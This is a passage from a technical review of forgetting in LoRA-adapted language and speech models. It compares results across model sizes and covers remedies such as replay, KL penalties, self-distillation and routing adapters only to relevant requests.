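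- simplifying a text
- replying with empathy
- guessing the question behind an answer
- explaining why two sentences are unrelated
- writing a headline

The adapters had a rank of 32 and a scaling factor of 2, and were applied to the key, value and output matrices in the attention layers. The learning rate was 0.0001 and the batch size was 8. The researchers chose these settings in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-weight model and used them for every model size.

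They measured general ability as the average score on HellaSwag, HumanEval, IFEval, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. The table shows results from ordinary training, without the remedies they tested later. Each row is an average over the five tasks, with seven random seeds per task.

| Weights | General score before | After | Points lost | Share lost | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 19.2% | 2.3 |
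| 3 billion | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 24.7% | 2.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 25.9% | 2.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 30.6% | 2.9 |

The largest model lost more than twice as many points as the smallest. With its adapter on, it scored slightly lower than the smallest model did without one. The relative size of the adapters doesn't explain the larger loss, since the largest model's adapter was only 0.28% of the size of its weights, compared with 0.46% for the smallest model.

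This result doesn't directly contradict the law, because the largest model Bethune and colleagues tested was smaller than the smallest one in this study. Larger models could lose less up to about a billion weights, with no further benefit beyond that. But the two studies differ in training methods, learning rates, tests and amounts of data, and any of these could matter more than the range of sizes.

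### Whisper in three sizes

*When Does Fine-Tuning Hurt?* (Cheung, Lam and Wu, 2026) directly compares adapters with full fine-tuning on three sizes of Whisper, a speech recognition model. The researchers trained the models for three passes over 23,304 recordings of mostly Cantonese speech, then tested them on Mandarin speech from 12 speakers. The table gives the share of characters the models got wrong, averaged over two seeds for the trained models.

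| Whisper model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9.84% | 12.40% | 12.45% |
| Medium | 6.87% | 8.99% | 7.02% |
| Large-v2 | 5.56% | 7.64% | 5.26% |

With LoRA, the error rate rose by 2.6 points in the small model and 0.15 points in the medium one, and fell by 0.3 points in the large one. LoRA reduced the error rate on the Cantonese validation recordings by 24 to 26 points at every size, so the larger models didn't lose less simply because they had learned less. This is good evidence that size can protect a model from the losses an adapter can cause, though it comes from one pair of related languages and only two seeds.

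With full fine-tuning, larger models lost slightly less in absolute terms but more relative to their starting error rates. From the smallest model to the largest, error rates rose by 2.56, 2.12 and 2.08 points, which were increases of 26%, 31% and 37%.

An earlier Mandarin test is less informative. In *Empowering Whisper as a Joint Multi-Talker and Target-Talker Speech Recognition System*, Meng, Kang and colleagues (2024) froze Whisper and added small trainable modules (not LoRA adapters) so that it could transcribe people talking over each other. They trained these modules on English and tested them on overlapping Mandarin speech. The error rates were 55.9% for the small model, 36.3% for the medium one and 28.9% for the large one. The larger models performed better after adaptation, but without scores for the unadapted models on the same test, we can't tell whether they lost less.

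### More to lose

Luo, Yang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that larger models forget more because they start with more ability to lose. Riemer and colleagues considered this explanation for their own results but doubted it, because larger models lost a larger share of their starting score as well as more points. However, a larger relative loss doesn't settle the question, for two reasons.

Guessing affects this comparison because four of the six tests have fixed answer options. A model that knew nothing would still score about 21 on average, assuming that guesses are right about a quarter of the time on TruthfulQA. From smallest to largest, the four models lost about 34%, 38%, 38% and 44% of their margin above 21. The largest still lost the most, but its share was about 1.3 times the smallest model's, compared with 1.6 times in the original percentages.

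The other is that an average combines abilities that training may affect differently. Suppose an adapter destroys a model's ability to write code and follow instructions, which two of the six tests measure, and leaves the other four scores unchanged. The scores in this table are invented, but the starting averages match those of the smallest and largest Qwen models.

| Model | Two destroyed abilities | Other four tests | Average before | Average after | Share lost |
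|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 each | 52 each | 48.0 | 34.7 | 28% |
| Large | 75 each | 65 each | 68.3 | 43.3 | 37% |

Both models lose the same two abilities, but the larger one seems to forget more, both in points and as a share of its score. Something similar may have happened in the Qwen experiment. Joshi and colleagues found that forgetting was concentrated in tests where the model has to write its answer, and a small model is likely to start with a low score on these tests.

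A second experiment by Cheung and colleagues also fits this explanation. They trained rank-8 adapters for two sizes of Qwen3-ASR, a speech recognition model that was already good at Cantonese. They used about six hours of people reading from scripts as training data and tested the models on spontaneous conversation.

| Learning rate | 0.6 billion weights: error rate | Rise | 1.7 billion weights: error rate | Rise |
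|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 11.4% | – | 9.1% | – |
| 0.00001 | 12.1% | 0.7 | 11.8% | 2.7 |
| 0.00003 | 13.0% | 1.6 | 13.0% | 3.9 |
| 0.0001 | 14.6% | 3.2 | 14.1% | 5.0 |

The larger model lost more accuracy at every learning rate. It had started 2.3 points ahead, and the adapter removed most or all of that lead.

Part of the reason may be that both models picked up the same habits from the training data. When Cheung and colleagues stopped counting differences in how numbers and certain Cantonese words were written, the rise in errors shrank by about half for two of the larger model's runs at the highest rate. A new spelling creates the same errors in a model of any size, so a model that used to make few errors loses more points.

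Forgetting can also be measured as the share of pretraining progress a model loses. Bethune and colleagues found that their smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress on one kind of text, and that larger models lost a smaller share. But larger models take so much more computing time to pretrain that the smaller share they lost represented more of it.

### The choice of test

Bethune and colleagues measured how well their models predicted ordinary text, while Riemer and colleagues measured how well theirs performed tasks. A model that no longer follows instructions properly may still predict web pages almost as well as before. The two studies could therefore have found opposite effects of size even if they had trained the same models in the same way.

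The effect of model size can change even between two tests of the same skill. Besides the conversations, Cheung and colleagues tested Qwen3-ASR on 2,000 other Cantonese recordings. At the highest learning rate, the error rate on these recordings rose by 2.2 points in the smaller model and 2.0 in the larger one. At the lowest learning rate, it rose by 0.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. Size hardly mattered on these recordings, even though the larger model forgot more on the conversations.

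Thede and colleagues tested far more abilities with their CapTrack suite and found no consistent trend with model size between 4 and 80 billion weights, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly.

### One learning rate for every size

A learning rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one, because larger models usually have wider layers. Suppose a layer's input x has n entries, and one training step moves every entry of a row of A by the learning rate η. If all these movements push the result in the same direction, the row's output changes by

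η(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

When the entries of x stay about the same size, this sum is proportional to n. The five models that Bethune and colleagues trained range in width from 512 to 2,048, so at the same learning rate, one step could change the output of A four times as much in the widest model as in the narrowest. Real steps don't align so exactly, and the effect applies only to A, because each row of B has r entries regardless of the layer's width.

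Riemer and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model size, while Bethune and colleagues used a lower one for their two largest. This difference could help explain why larger models did badly in one study and well in the other.

In the speech results, whether the larger model loses less depends on how researchers choose the learning rate. At any shared learning rate, the larger Qwen3-ASR model lost more on conversations than the smaller one. But the larger model lost less at 0.00001 than the smaller model did at 0.0001 (2.7 points against 3.2). The lower learning rate would be a reasonable choice for anyone adapting the larger model, because it didn't hurt performance on the target task, where the error rate was 3.2%, compared with 3.3% at the higher learning rate.

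When researchers have tried many settings for each size, the disadvantage of larger models has mostly disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions and found the same trade-off at every size, where high accuracy on the new task always came with a large loss of general ability. Joshi and colleagues found that a 14-billion-weight model could still forget catastrophically under some settings, but that others gave it similar gains with little or no forgetting.

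Both studies used full fine-tuning, so they did not test whether a shared learning rate caused the larger Qwen models' losses with adapters, though it probably did. A developer who has found good settings on a small model should retune the learning rate when training an adapter for a large one.

### Spare capacity and the amount of data

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that long pretraining can use up most of a small model's capacity to store information, so new information must displace some of the old. A larger model, or one with less pretraining, has more unused capacity.

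They tested this on small models they had pretrained themselves. In one experiment, they gave copies of a 6-million-weight model different amounts of pretraining on English text, then trained each copy on Spanish to the same target loss. The copies with more pretraining forgot more English. In another, they pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss on English. After training on Spanish, again to the same loss, the larger models had forgotten less.

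The second experiment is the best evidence that size itself can protect a model, because all the models started at the same loss and learned the new task equally well. It doesn't completely isolate size, because larger models need less text to reach a given loss and so had less pretraining. Marek and colleagues think that larger size and less pretraining both leave a model with spare capacity.

If capacity is the limit, forgetting should depend on the amount of new data relative to the size of the model. Bethune and colleagues' law has this form, and Liu and Niehues reached a similar conclusion about translation models.

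But capacity can't explain the Qwen results. Riemer and colleagues cut off their training examples at 512 tokens, so 1,000 examples contain at most 512,000 tokens. At Thinking Machines' rates of one bit per token and two bits per weight, those examples hold at most about 512,000 bits of new information, while even the smallest Qwen model can hold about 3 billion bits, nearly 6,000 times as much. And if the four models had similar amounts of pretraining, the smallest should have been closest to its limit and forgotten the most, but it forgot the least.

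The two sets of results may therefore describe different kinds of forgetting. Bethune and colleagues trained their smallest model on up to 0.7 tokens per weight, which may be enough to displace what it had learned. The Qwen models were trained on at most 0.0003 tokens per weight, so their losses more likely came from changes in behaviour, such as ignoring instructions or answering in the style of the training data. Extra capacity does not obviously protect against such changes.

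### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test these explanations, researchers would need to vary size, data and learning rate independently within one family of models. For example, they could take models with 1, 4 and 16 billion weights and train adapters of the same rank for each on 1, 4 and 16 million tokens of the same task. They could then compare the models on the same dataset, which holds the amount of data constant, or on datasets proportional to model size, which holds the amount of data per weight constant.

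With five learning rates and three seeds, this would take 135 training runs. The researchers should compare models that made similar gains on the target task, and measure forgetting with multiple-choice questions, written answers and loss on general text.

They would also need to account for differences in the models' starting scores. One way is to use only questions that all three models answered correctly before training, and count how many each model gets wrong afterward. Every model would then start at 100%, so none would have more points to lose than another.

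| Possible cause | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Larger models have more to lose | They lose more on the full tests, but not on questions that every model had answered correctly |
| The shared learning rate is too high for them | They lose more at the same rate, but not when each model has its own best rate |
| The amount of data per weight matters | They lose less on the same dataset, but about the same when data grow in proportion to size |
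| The choice of test matters | They lose more on written answers, but not in loss on general text |

More than one of these could be true. The larger Whisper models kept their ability in Mandarin when trained with LoRA, but not when all their weights were trained. Repeating the runs with full fine-tuning would also show whether this holds for language models.

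## Mixing in general data and penalising drift from the base model

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't penalise an adapter for damaging other abilities. Replay changes this by mixing general examples into the training data, and a KL penalty does so by raising the loss when the model's output probabilities move away from the base model's. Either can prevent most forgetting, but a poor choice of general data can make replay useless or harmful.

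### How replay works

Developers who use replay go through four steps:

1. They collect general examples, such as web pages or instructions with answers.
2. They choose the replay rate, ρ (rho), which is the number of general examples for each target example.
3. They shuffle the general and target examples together, so that both kinds appear throughout training.
4. They train on the mixture, then test the target task and general abilities.

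At a mixing rate of ρ, general examples make up ρ/(1 + ρ) of the training data. That is half the data at a rate of 1 and 1% at a rate of about 0.01. If all the examples are equally long, training takes 1 + ρ times as much compute as training on the narrow data alone.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why this helps. Any adapter with A = (1, c) and B = (1, 0) gave the right output for the target input (1, 0), but it changed the output for (0, 1) by c. Suppose the training data also include (0, 1), with the base model's output as the right output. The squared error on that example is c², so training pushes c towards zero, and the adapter still does the target task perfectly. Replay produces the same harmless adapter as projection, but nobody has to calculate which directions to protect. Like projection, it protects only inputs that resemble the sample.

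### Adding a KL penalty

Riemer and colleagues combined replay with a KL penalty. Apart from a constant factor, their adapters minimise

target loss + β × KL divergence + ρ × replay loss

- The target loss is the ordinary loss on the target answers.
- The KL divergence measures how far the adapter has moved the model's output probabilities on target examples. Its weight is β (beta).
- The replay loss is the next-token loss on general text. It has a weight of ρ because a higher rate means more general examples.

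The penalty is calculated from the output probabilities of both the base model and the adapted one. In full fine-tuning, developers have to keep a copy of the original model in memory alongside the one being trained, which takes another 14 gigabytes for 7 billion 16-bit weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the software can run the base model by temporarily switching the adapter off, without storing a second copy.

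The penalty still slows training. The adapted and base models produce different activations from the first adapted layer onward, so the base model needs its own full forward pass, which adds roughly 50% to the compute of LoRA training. This holds even when the adapter is small, although Riemer and colleagues suggest that the extra pass then adds little.

### What the remedies achieved with LoRA

Riemer and colleagues tested these remedies on the Qwen2.5 adapters from the previous section, each trained on 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.0001. Because Qwen's pretraining data are secret, they substituted OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The table gives averages over four model sizes and five writing tasks.

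| Remedy | Forgetting, points | Target gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Replay, ρ = 1 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Replay, ρ = 1, and KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The forgetting column is in points on general benchmarks, while the target gain column is in BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare an answer with a reference answer. The models already scored about 81 before training, so a difference of 0.7 points is a large part of their gain.

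Replay alone removed about two thirds of the forgetting and hardly affected the target task. It more than doubled the amount of training text, because each general example filled the whole 512-token limit. Higher replay rates required much more training text and brought little benefit. Forgetting was 4.6 points at a rate of 3 and 4.9 points at a rate of 7.

The KL penalty alone, at a weight of 0.01, prevented more forgetting but reduced the target gain by over a quarter. A weight of 0.1 eliminated forgetting but also most of the learning, leaving a gain of 0.7. A weight of 0.001 kept the full gain but left 8.4 points of forgetting.

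Combining replay with this weakest penalty kept the full gain and removed more than 80% of the forgetting, but the combination was less effective for large models. The 14-billion-parameter model still lost 5.3 points, compared with 1.3 for the smallest model. Raising the penalty to 0.01 eliminated the large model's drop but cut its target gain from 2.9 to 1.3.

All these runs used the same learning rate and a scaling factor of 2. A lower learning rate or scaling factor might have caused much less forgetting even without replay or the penalty, so the table probably overstates how much they would help in a well-tuned run.

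### When 1% of pretraining data is enough

Bethune and colleagues found that a much smaller share could work. Mixing in 1% pretraining data prevented most forgetting and barely changed the loss on the target text. When target data were scarce, it sometimes improved that loss by reducing overfitting. The finding has several conditions:

- The models had at most 1.27 billion weights, and the researchers trained all of them.
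- The general data came from the real pretraining set, with no repeated passages.
- Forgetting meant a rise in loss on pretraining text, not lower scores on tasks.
- The researchers kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out target text.

Even under these conditions, mixing in 1% pretraining data isn't always enough. For a 41-million-weight model trained on 30 million tokens of scientific papers, their scaling law gives a rise in loss of 0.68 with no pretraining data, 0.22 with 1% and 0.11 with 5%. For the largest model, 1% reduces the rise from 0.11 to 0.07. Most of that 0.07 is the law's fixed rise of 0.06, which replay doesn't reduce.

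The total amount of pretraining text mixed in can also be small. One run had used only 600,000 pretraining tokens when it reached its best target loss, after about 1,800 steps. In later tests with a limited supply, as few as 32,000 tokens were enough for short runs on small target datasets. In long runs, the model trained on the same passages so often that it overfitted to them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

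A much larger share of less suitable data can do almost nothing to preserve general abilities. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) compares full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 on Portuguese medical material with and without replay, where half of the replay mixture came from FineWeb, a mostly English web collection. With the smaller of two training sets, average scores outside the target fell by 1.9 points without replay and 1.4 with it. With the larger set, they fell by 4.7 points without replay, and replay helped even less. Replay also lowered scores on the target task. Four of the five general tests were in Portuguese, so Portuguese web pages might have worked better.

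### Substitute text and what to learn from it

Developers who fine-tune a fully open model can replay its original training data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron 3 Super whose developers included some of the model's public post-training data in their training mix. They also added examples generated by the unmodified model to target abilities such as chat, instruction following and reasoning.

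When a model's pretraining data are unavailable, training on a substitute can make forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues trained the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are secret, so they used data from OLMo 3 instead. Ordinary next-token training on this text increased forgetting, but using the same text to penalise KL divergence from the original model almost eliminated it.

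Suppose the base model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the adapter hasn't changed them. In the substitute text, these tokens come next with frequencies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Each training step changes the model's score for a token in proportion to its target probability minus its current one. With next-token loss, the average changes are proportional to −0.4, 0 and +0.4, so the model learns a new style of writing. With a KL penalty, the targets are the base model's own probabilities, so the penalty doesn't change the scores until the adapter's probabilities differ from the base model's.

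This doesn't explain why OpenWebText helped Riemer and colleagues, who also used next-token loss. Their adapters had done so much damage that training on ordinary text may have helped, even in the wrong style. Since LoRA keeps the base model available, a developer using substitute text can apply the KL penalty to that text as well and avoid the risk.

### Replaying the model's own writing

A language model can also generate its own replay data. Marek and colleagues gave Llama only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. It produced text resembling its pretraining data, including a medical article, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. With a KL penalty, this text prevented forgetting as well as the OLMo data did. In their own 205-million-weight model, generated text also worked about as well as real pretraining data.

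Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying examples that the model had generated. They couldn't get enough variety in the examples for replay to make a meaningful difference, but they give no scores or details of how they prompted the model.

*InstructReplay* offers a likely explanation for the conflict. It trained all the weights of three instruction-following models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts. For replay, each original model answered 9,600 general instructions covering instruction following, academic tasks, maths, code and translation. Every training step used equal numbers of new-fact examples and replayed answers, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The table compares this method's results with those of several alternatives, averaged over the three models and two subjects.

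| Replayed text | What the model learns to match | Forgetting, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 |
| The new factual answers | Original model's probabilities | 20.6 |
| Unprompted text from the original model | Original model's probabilities | 9.2 |
| General instructions with a dataset's answers | Next token | 7.5 |
| General instructions with the original model's answers | Next token | 3.1 |
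| General instructions with the original model's answers | Original model's probabilities | 2.4 |

The last method taught the models as many new facts as ordinary fine-tuning did. Using the original model's answers made a large difference, but matching full probabilities instead of single tokens made little.

Answer length helps explain why. The new factual answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After ordinary fine-tuning, the typical response to an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. Given a prompt for a letter to a friend, a fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence. Replaying full-length answers trains the model to keep producing them.

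General instructions also supply the variety that Riemer and colleagues couldn't get, since each one asks for something different. They keep the model in the role of an assistant too, which unprompted text doesn't. Marek and colleagues may have missed this weakness of unprompted text because they measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests. Scores on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, fell by only 0.4 points in the *InstructReplay* experiments even without replay.

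The table's second row seems to contradict Riemer and colleagues, who prevented most forgetting with a penalty on target examples alone. The difference may be that their models could already write headlines and simplify text, so they could improve without changing much. A model that learns new facts has to change its probabilities on the target answers, and the penalty discourages that change. The penalty in the second row may also have been too weak to do much, since the models learned nearly as many facts with it as without it.

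### Why training on a model's own answers can help

Developers can use the model's own answers to teach the new task as well as to protect old abilities through replay. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on other people's answers with reinforcement learning, which samples answers from the model and rewards the correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on maths, science and tool use, with dozens of settings. At similar target scores, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

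Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, X and Y. The base model gives X with a probability of 0.4, Y with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.5. Rewarding correct samples raises X and Y in proportion, to 0.8 and 0.2. A dataset that always answers Y would instead train the model to give Y every time. Both models are now always right, but their distances from the base model differ:

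- after rewarding correct samples: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69
- after training on Y alone: ln(1/0.1) = 2.30

This distance is the KL divergence with the two models' roles swapped. The usual version is infinite when the new model rules out an answer. The researchers proved that discarding the base model's wrong answers and scaling up the probabilities of the rest gives the closest model to the base that is always right.

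The link between KL divergence and forgetting was tested on a small image network. The network first learned to recognise clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and was then trained further only on the digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The KL divergence between the network before and after this further training, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes. Measures of how far its weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

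The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that used ordinary training on the correct labels closest to the network's original answers. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the benefit came from staying close to the original answers, and reinforcement learning was just one way to do that.

For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. In the later test on biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative for instruction following, so the link may not hold in general. A model can also change elsewhere even if its answers on the new task stay close to its old ones.

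### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many developers have only a set of good examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method for this case. One model plays two roles:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, receives the question together with a good example answer.
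3. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher calculates which token it would have written next.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student trains on its own outputs, and the teacher changes only what the example warrants. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5 7B answered 42% of the questions correctly without example answers and all of them with the examples. Its KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 with the examples, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

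Self-distillation taught the model new facts better than ordinary fine-tuning did. The researchers generated questions and answers from about 200,000 tokens of articles about natural disasters in 2025. After self-distillation on these, the model answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, it scored 98%, compared with 80%.

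The main weakness of self-distillation is that the teacher has to be good at learning from examples. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but scored 4 points higher with a 7-billion-weight model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-weight model. *InstructReplay* also found that self-distillation worked poorly with small models, which learned about half as many facts as they did with ordinary fine-tuning and still lost 14.2 points of general ability.

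Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The student also sometimes copies phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text". Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixes this.

*iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method uses the teacher's probabilities as the complete target, which favours learning over retention. *iSDFT* limits how far each target can follow the teacher.

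### How well ordinary fine-tuning can compete

Joshi and colleagues tested whether self-distillation still performs better when developers tune both methods for both target gain and retention of general abilities. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and chose the settings with the highest sum of target gain and change in general ability.

| Target task | Ordinary: gain | Ordinary: loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss |
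|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| ToolUse | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods are almost equal on science and tool use, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. With the loss limited to 3 points, it gained 18.5 points there, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Part of its advantage may come from a search over twice as many settings.

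These results show that a model doesn't have to train on its own answers to avoid forgetting. They also show that self-distillation needs careful tuning. Choosing its bar exam settings by target score alone would have increased the gain by 0.1 points and the loss by 3.1 points.

Joshi and colleagues didn't test LoRA. For an adapter, it is sensible to tune ordinary training first, then try self-distillation if forgetting remains high and the model is large enough to learn well from examples.

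### Whether reasoning in the training answers protects general ability

Including reasoning in the training answers, rather than just the result, might protect a model's general abilities, because it makes them more like the longer answers that the model normally writes. Ashkboos and colleagues tested this with their Qwen3-8B adapters for sorting financial headlines by type of event. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the labels and an average of 474 tokens of reasoning for each headline.

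They trained some adapters on the label alone and others on the reasoning followed by the label. For the second group, the loss was

λ × label loss + (1 − λ) × reasoning loss

Each loss was averaged over its own tokens so that the long reasoning didn't outweigh the short label. The table shows results for one set of training settings, averaged over three seeds. "Most likely label" is how often the model gave the right label the highest probability.

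| Training answers | Event accuracy | Most likely label | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.3% | 52.6% | 62.2% | 84.3% |
| Label only | 80.6% | 83.3% | 62.5% | 84.5% |
| Reasoning and label, λ = 0.7 | 80.1% | 72.2% | 62.8% | 85.0% |
| Reasoning and label, λ = 0.9 | 78.3% | 64.8% | 63.7% | 83.4% |

Reasoning raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most about a point, and made the model worse at the target task. Splitting the rank between one adapter for reasoning and another for labels didn't help, nor did shortening the reasoning.

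This is weak evidence about whether reasoning protects against forgetting, because the researchers had kept only the settings where training on labels alone caused no forgetting, so there was none for the reasoning to prevent. A fairer test would add reasoning to the training data in a setting where training on labels alone causes severe forgetting.

Ashkboos and colleagues also switched off the model's reasoning mode during testing, so their tests could have missed some damage. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found such damage in Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical answers without reasoning lowered its accuracy on the medical task from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%, with an average response of 4,180 tokens. Developers who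 train a reasoning model on short answers should therefore test it with reasoning switched on.

### Choosing a mixture

The general data should cover every kind of behaviour that the adapter must leave unchanged. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) measured how much this breadth matters. They trained Qwen3-4B to identify the opinions expressed in short texts, and replayed either one general task or four (academic questions, school maths, common sense and yes-or-no reading questions). They then tested the model on four tasks that weren't in the replay data.

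| Replay data | Change on the four other tasks, points |
|---|---|
| None | −4.3 |
| One task | −4.0 |
| Four tasks, real examples | +0.9 |
| Four tasks, generated by the model | +1.1 |

The model gained about 28 points on the new task in every case. Replaying one task hardly helped, whereas replaying four tasks protected abilities that the replay data didn't directly include. But those abilities were closely related to the replayed tasks, such as solving a second set of school maths problems, so this doesn't show that the same replay would protect the model's refusals or its Thai. A developer who wants to preserve those should add harmful requests and Thai instructions to the replay data, paired with the base model's own answers.

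When there is room to replay only a few tasks, the model may be able to help choose them. Cho and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B information about a new medical task and prompted it to pick two of the four general tasks to replay. After training, the model kept 95.7% of its previously correct answers on the other tasks, compared with 92.9% when the two tasks were picked at random and 96.0% when all four were replayed. Smaller models picked no better than chance.

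Replay should add to the target data instead of replacing them. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical examples with general ones. The largest drop on any other task shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.2 points to 0.5.

To find the right proportion, a developer could:

1. Tune the learning rate without replay, and stop there if the loss of general ability is acceptable.
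2. Otherwise, try replay rates of 0.1 and 1 with KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, keeping the number of passes through the target data the same.
3. Repeat the best combination at a higher learning rate, since Marek and colleagues found that replay allowed faster training without much forgetting.
4. Set a maximum loss for each important ability, and choose the largest target gain within those limits.

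These KL weights are only a starting point. If the software sums the divergence over an answer's tokens instead of averaging it, the same weight gives a much stronger penalty on long answers.

The tests need to include kinds of text that are not in the replay data. In *GAIN* (2026), which covers the same GPT-2 experiments as Yao and colleagues, training a rank-8 adapter on eight kinds of text in turn raised perplexity on the earlier kinds by 11.7%. When the researchers saved 16 passages of each kind and replayed some at every fourth step, perplexity on the earlier kinds finished 13.7% below the base model's, with slightly worse results on the newest text. This shows that replay can preserve performance on the kinds of text it contains, but the test included no others.

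Developers should therefore keep three separate sets of general data: one for replay, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test. The final test should include whole tasks and languages that appear in neither of the other sets, as well as new questions from the replayed tasks and languages. If the model keeps its scores only on the replayed tasks, the mixture is too narrow.

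## Applying the adapter only where it helps

An ordinary adapter acts on every request, even those unrelated to its training. Replay and penalties can make it less harmful on unrelated requests. Developers can instead switch off an attached adapter for those requests, which restores the base model's answers. The benefit depends on how often the router, the component that decides when the adapter acts, chooses correctly.

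### What the wrong adapter costs

In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2025) trained separate adapters on school maths, medical exam questions and story writing, then tested each adapter on all three tasks. The maths and medical scores are percentages of correct answers. The writing score measures how many words a story shares with a reference text.

| Test | Base model | Maths adapter | Medical adapter | Writing adapter |
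|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Medicine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63.1 | 0.6 |
| Writing | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |

The paper says the wrong adapter often does worse than the base model, but this happened in only two of the six mismatched cases, both in maths. The test also had little room to show damage, because the base model's scores were already low. It got 0.5% on multiple-choice medical questions, far below guessing, probably because it failed to answer in the expected format.

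Losses are larger when the base model already has a useful ability. In one experiment described below, an adapter for sorting news articles cut Qwen3-8B's score on legal tasks from 71.9% to 44.7%.

### When a router is worth having

Suppose an adapter gains G points on its target requests and loses L points on all others. The average change across all requests is

p × t × G − (1 − p) × f × L

- p is the share of requests that belong to the target task.
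- t is the share of target requests on which the router activates the adapter.
- f is the false activation rate, the share of other requests on which the router activates it by mistake.

The table uses invented but realistic numbers: a gain of 8 points, a loss of 15, and 30% of requests on target.

| Router | t | f | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, adapter always on | 100% | 100% | −8.1 |
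| None, adapter always off | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 95% | 5% | +1.8 |
| More false activations | 95% | 22% | about 0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | +2.4 |

Even a fairly inaccurate router is much better than leaving this adapter on for every request. But the same router can do harm when target requests are rare. If only 5% of requests are on target, a router that is right 95% of the time lowers the average score by 0.3 points compared with never using the adapter. Half of its activations are then mistakes, and each mistake loses 15 points while each correct activation gains only 8. The router breaks even when about 9% of requests are on target.

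With these figures, a router that estimates the probability that a request is on target should activate the adapter only when that probability is above 15/(8 + 15), or about 65%. A threshold of 50% would be too low because activating the adapter on an off-target request does more harm than leaving it off for an on-target one.

This calculation assumes that the adapter causes the average loss on requests where the router activates it by mistake. But the router is most likely to make that mistake on requests that resemble the target task, and the adapter may do more or less damage on those than on others.

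### One decision per request

The simplest router is a classifier that uses the prompt to select one adapter, or none, for the whole answer. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a version without the "none" option in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*. They had five adapters for Llama 3 models, covering maths, science questions, medicine, reading comprehension and grammar. They trained BERT to identify a prompt's subject, using at most 1,000 prompts per subject.

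The classifier picked the right subject 99.7% of the time. With the 3-billion-weight Llama, average accuracy on the five tasks was 72.8%, slightly better than the 72.1% from the researchers' own, more elaborate router. But all the test prompts came from the same five datasets as the training prompts. A request to translate a poem would still get one of the five adapters, and the 99.7% figure doesn't measure how often that would do harm.

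LoGo, the method in *LoRA on the Go*, needs no trained router. Lee, Das and colleagues made 260 adapters for each of three base models, with one task per adapter. For each request, LoGo runs the prompt through the model once with all the adapters attached. It then measures the size of each adapter's contribution, ‖ΔWx‖, at the last token in the last layer. It keeps the 20 adapters with the largest contributions and mixes them in proportion to the size of those contributions.

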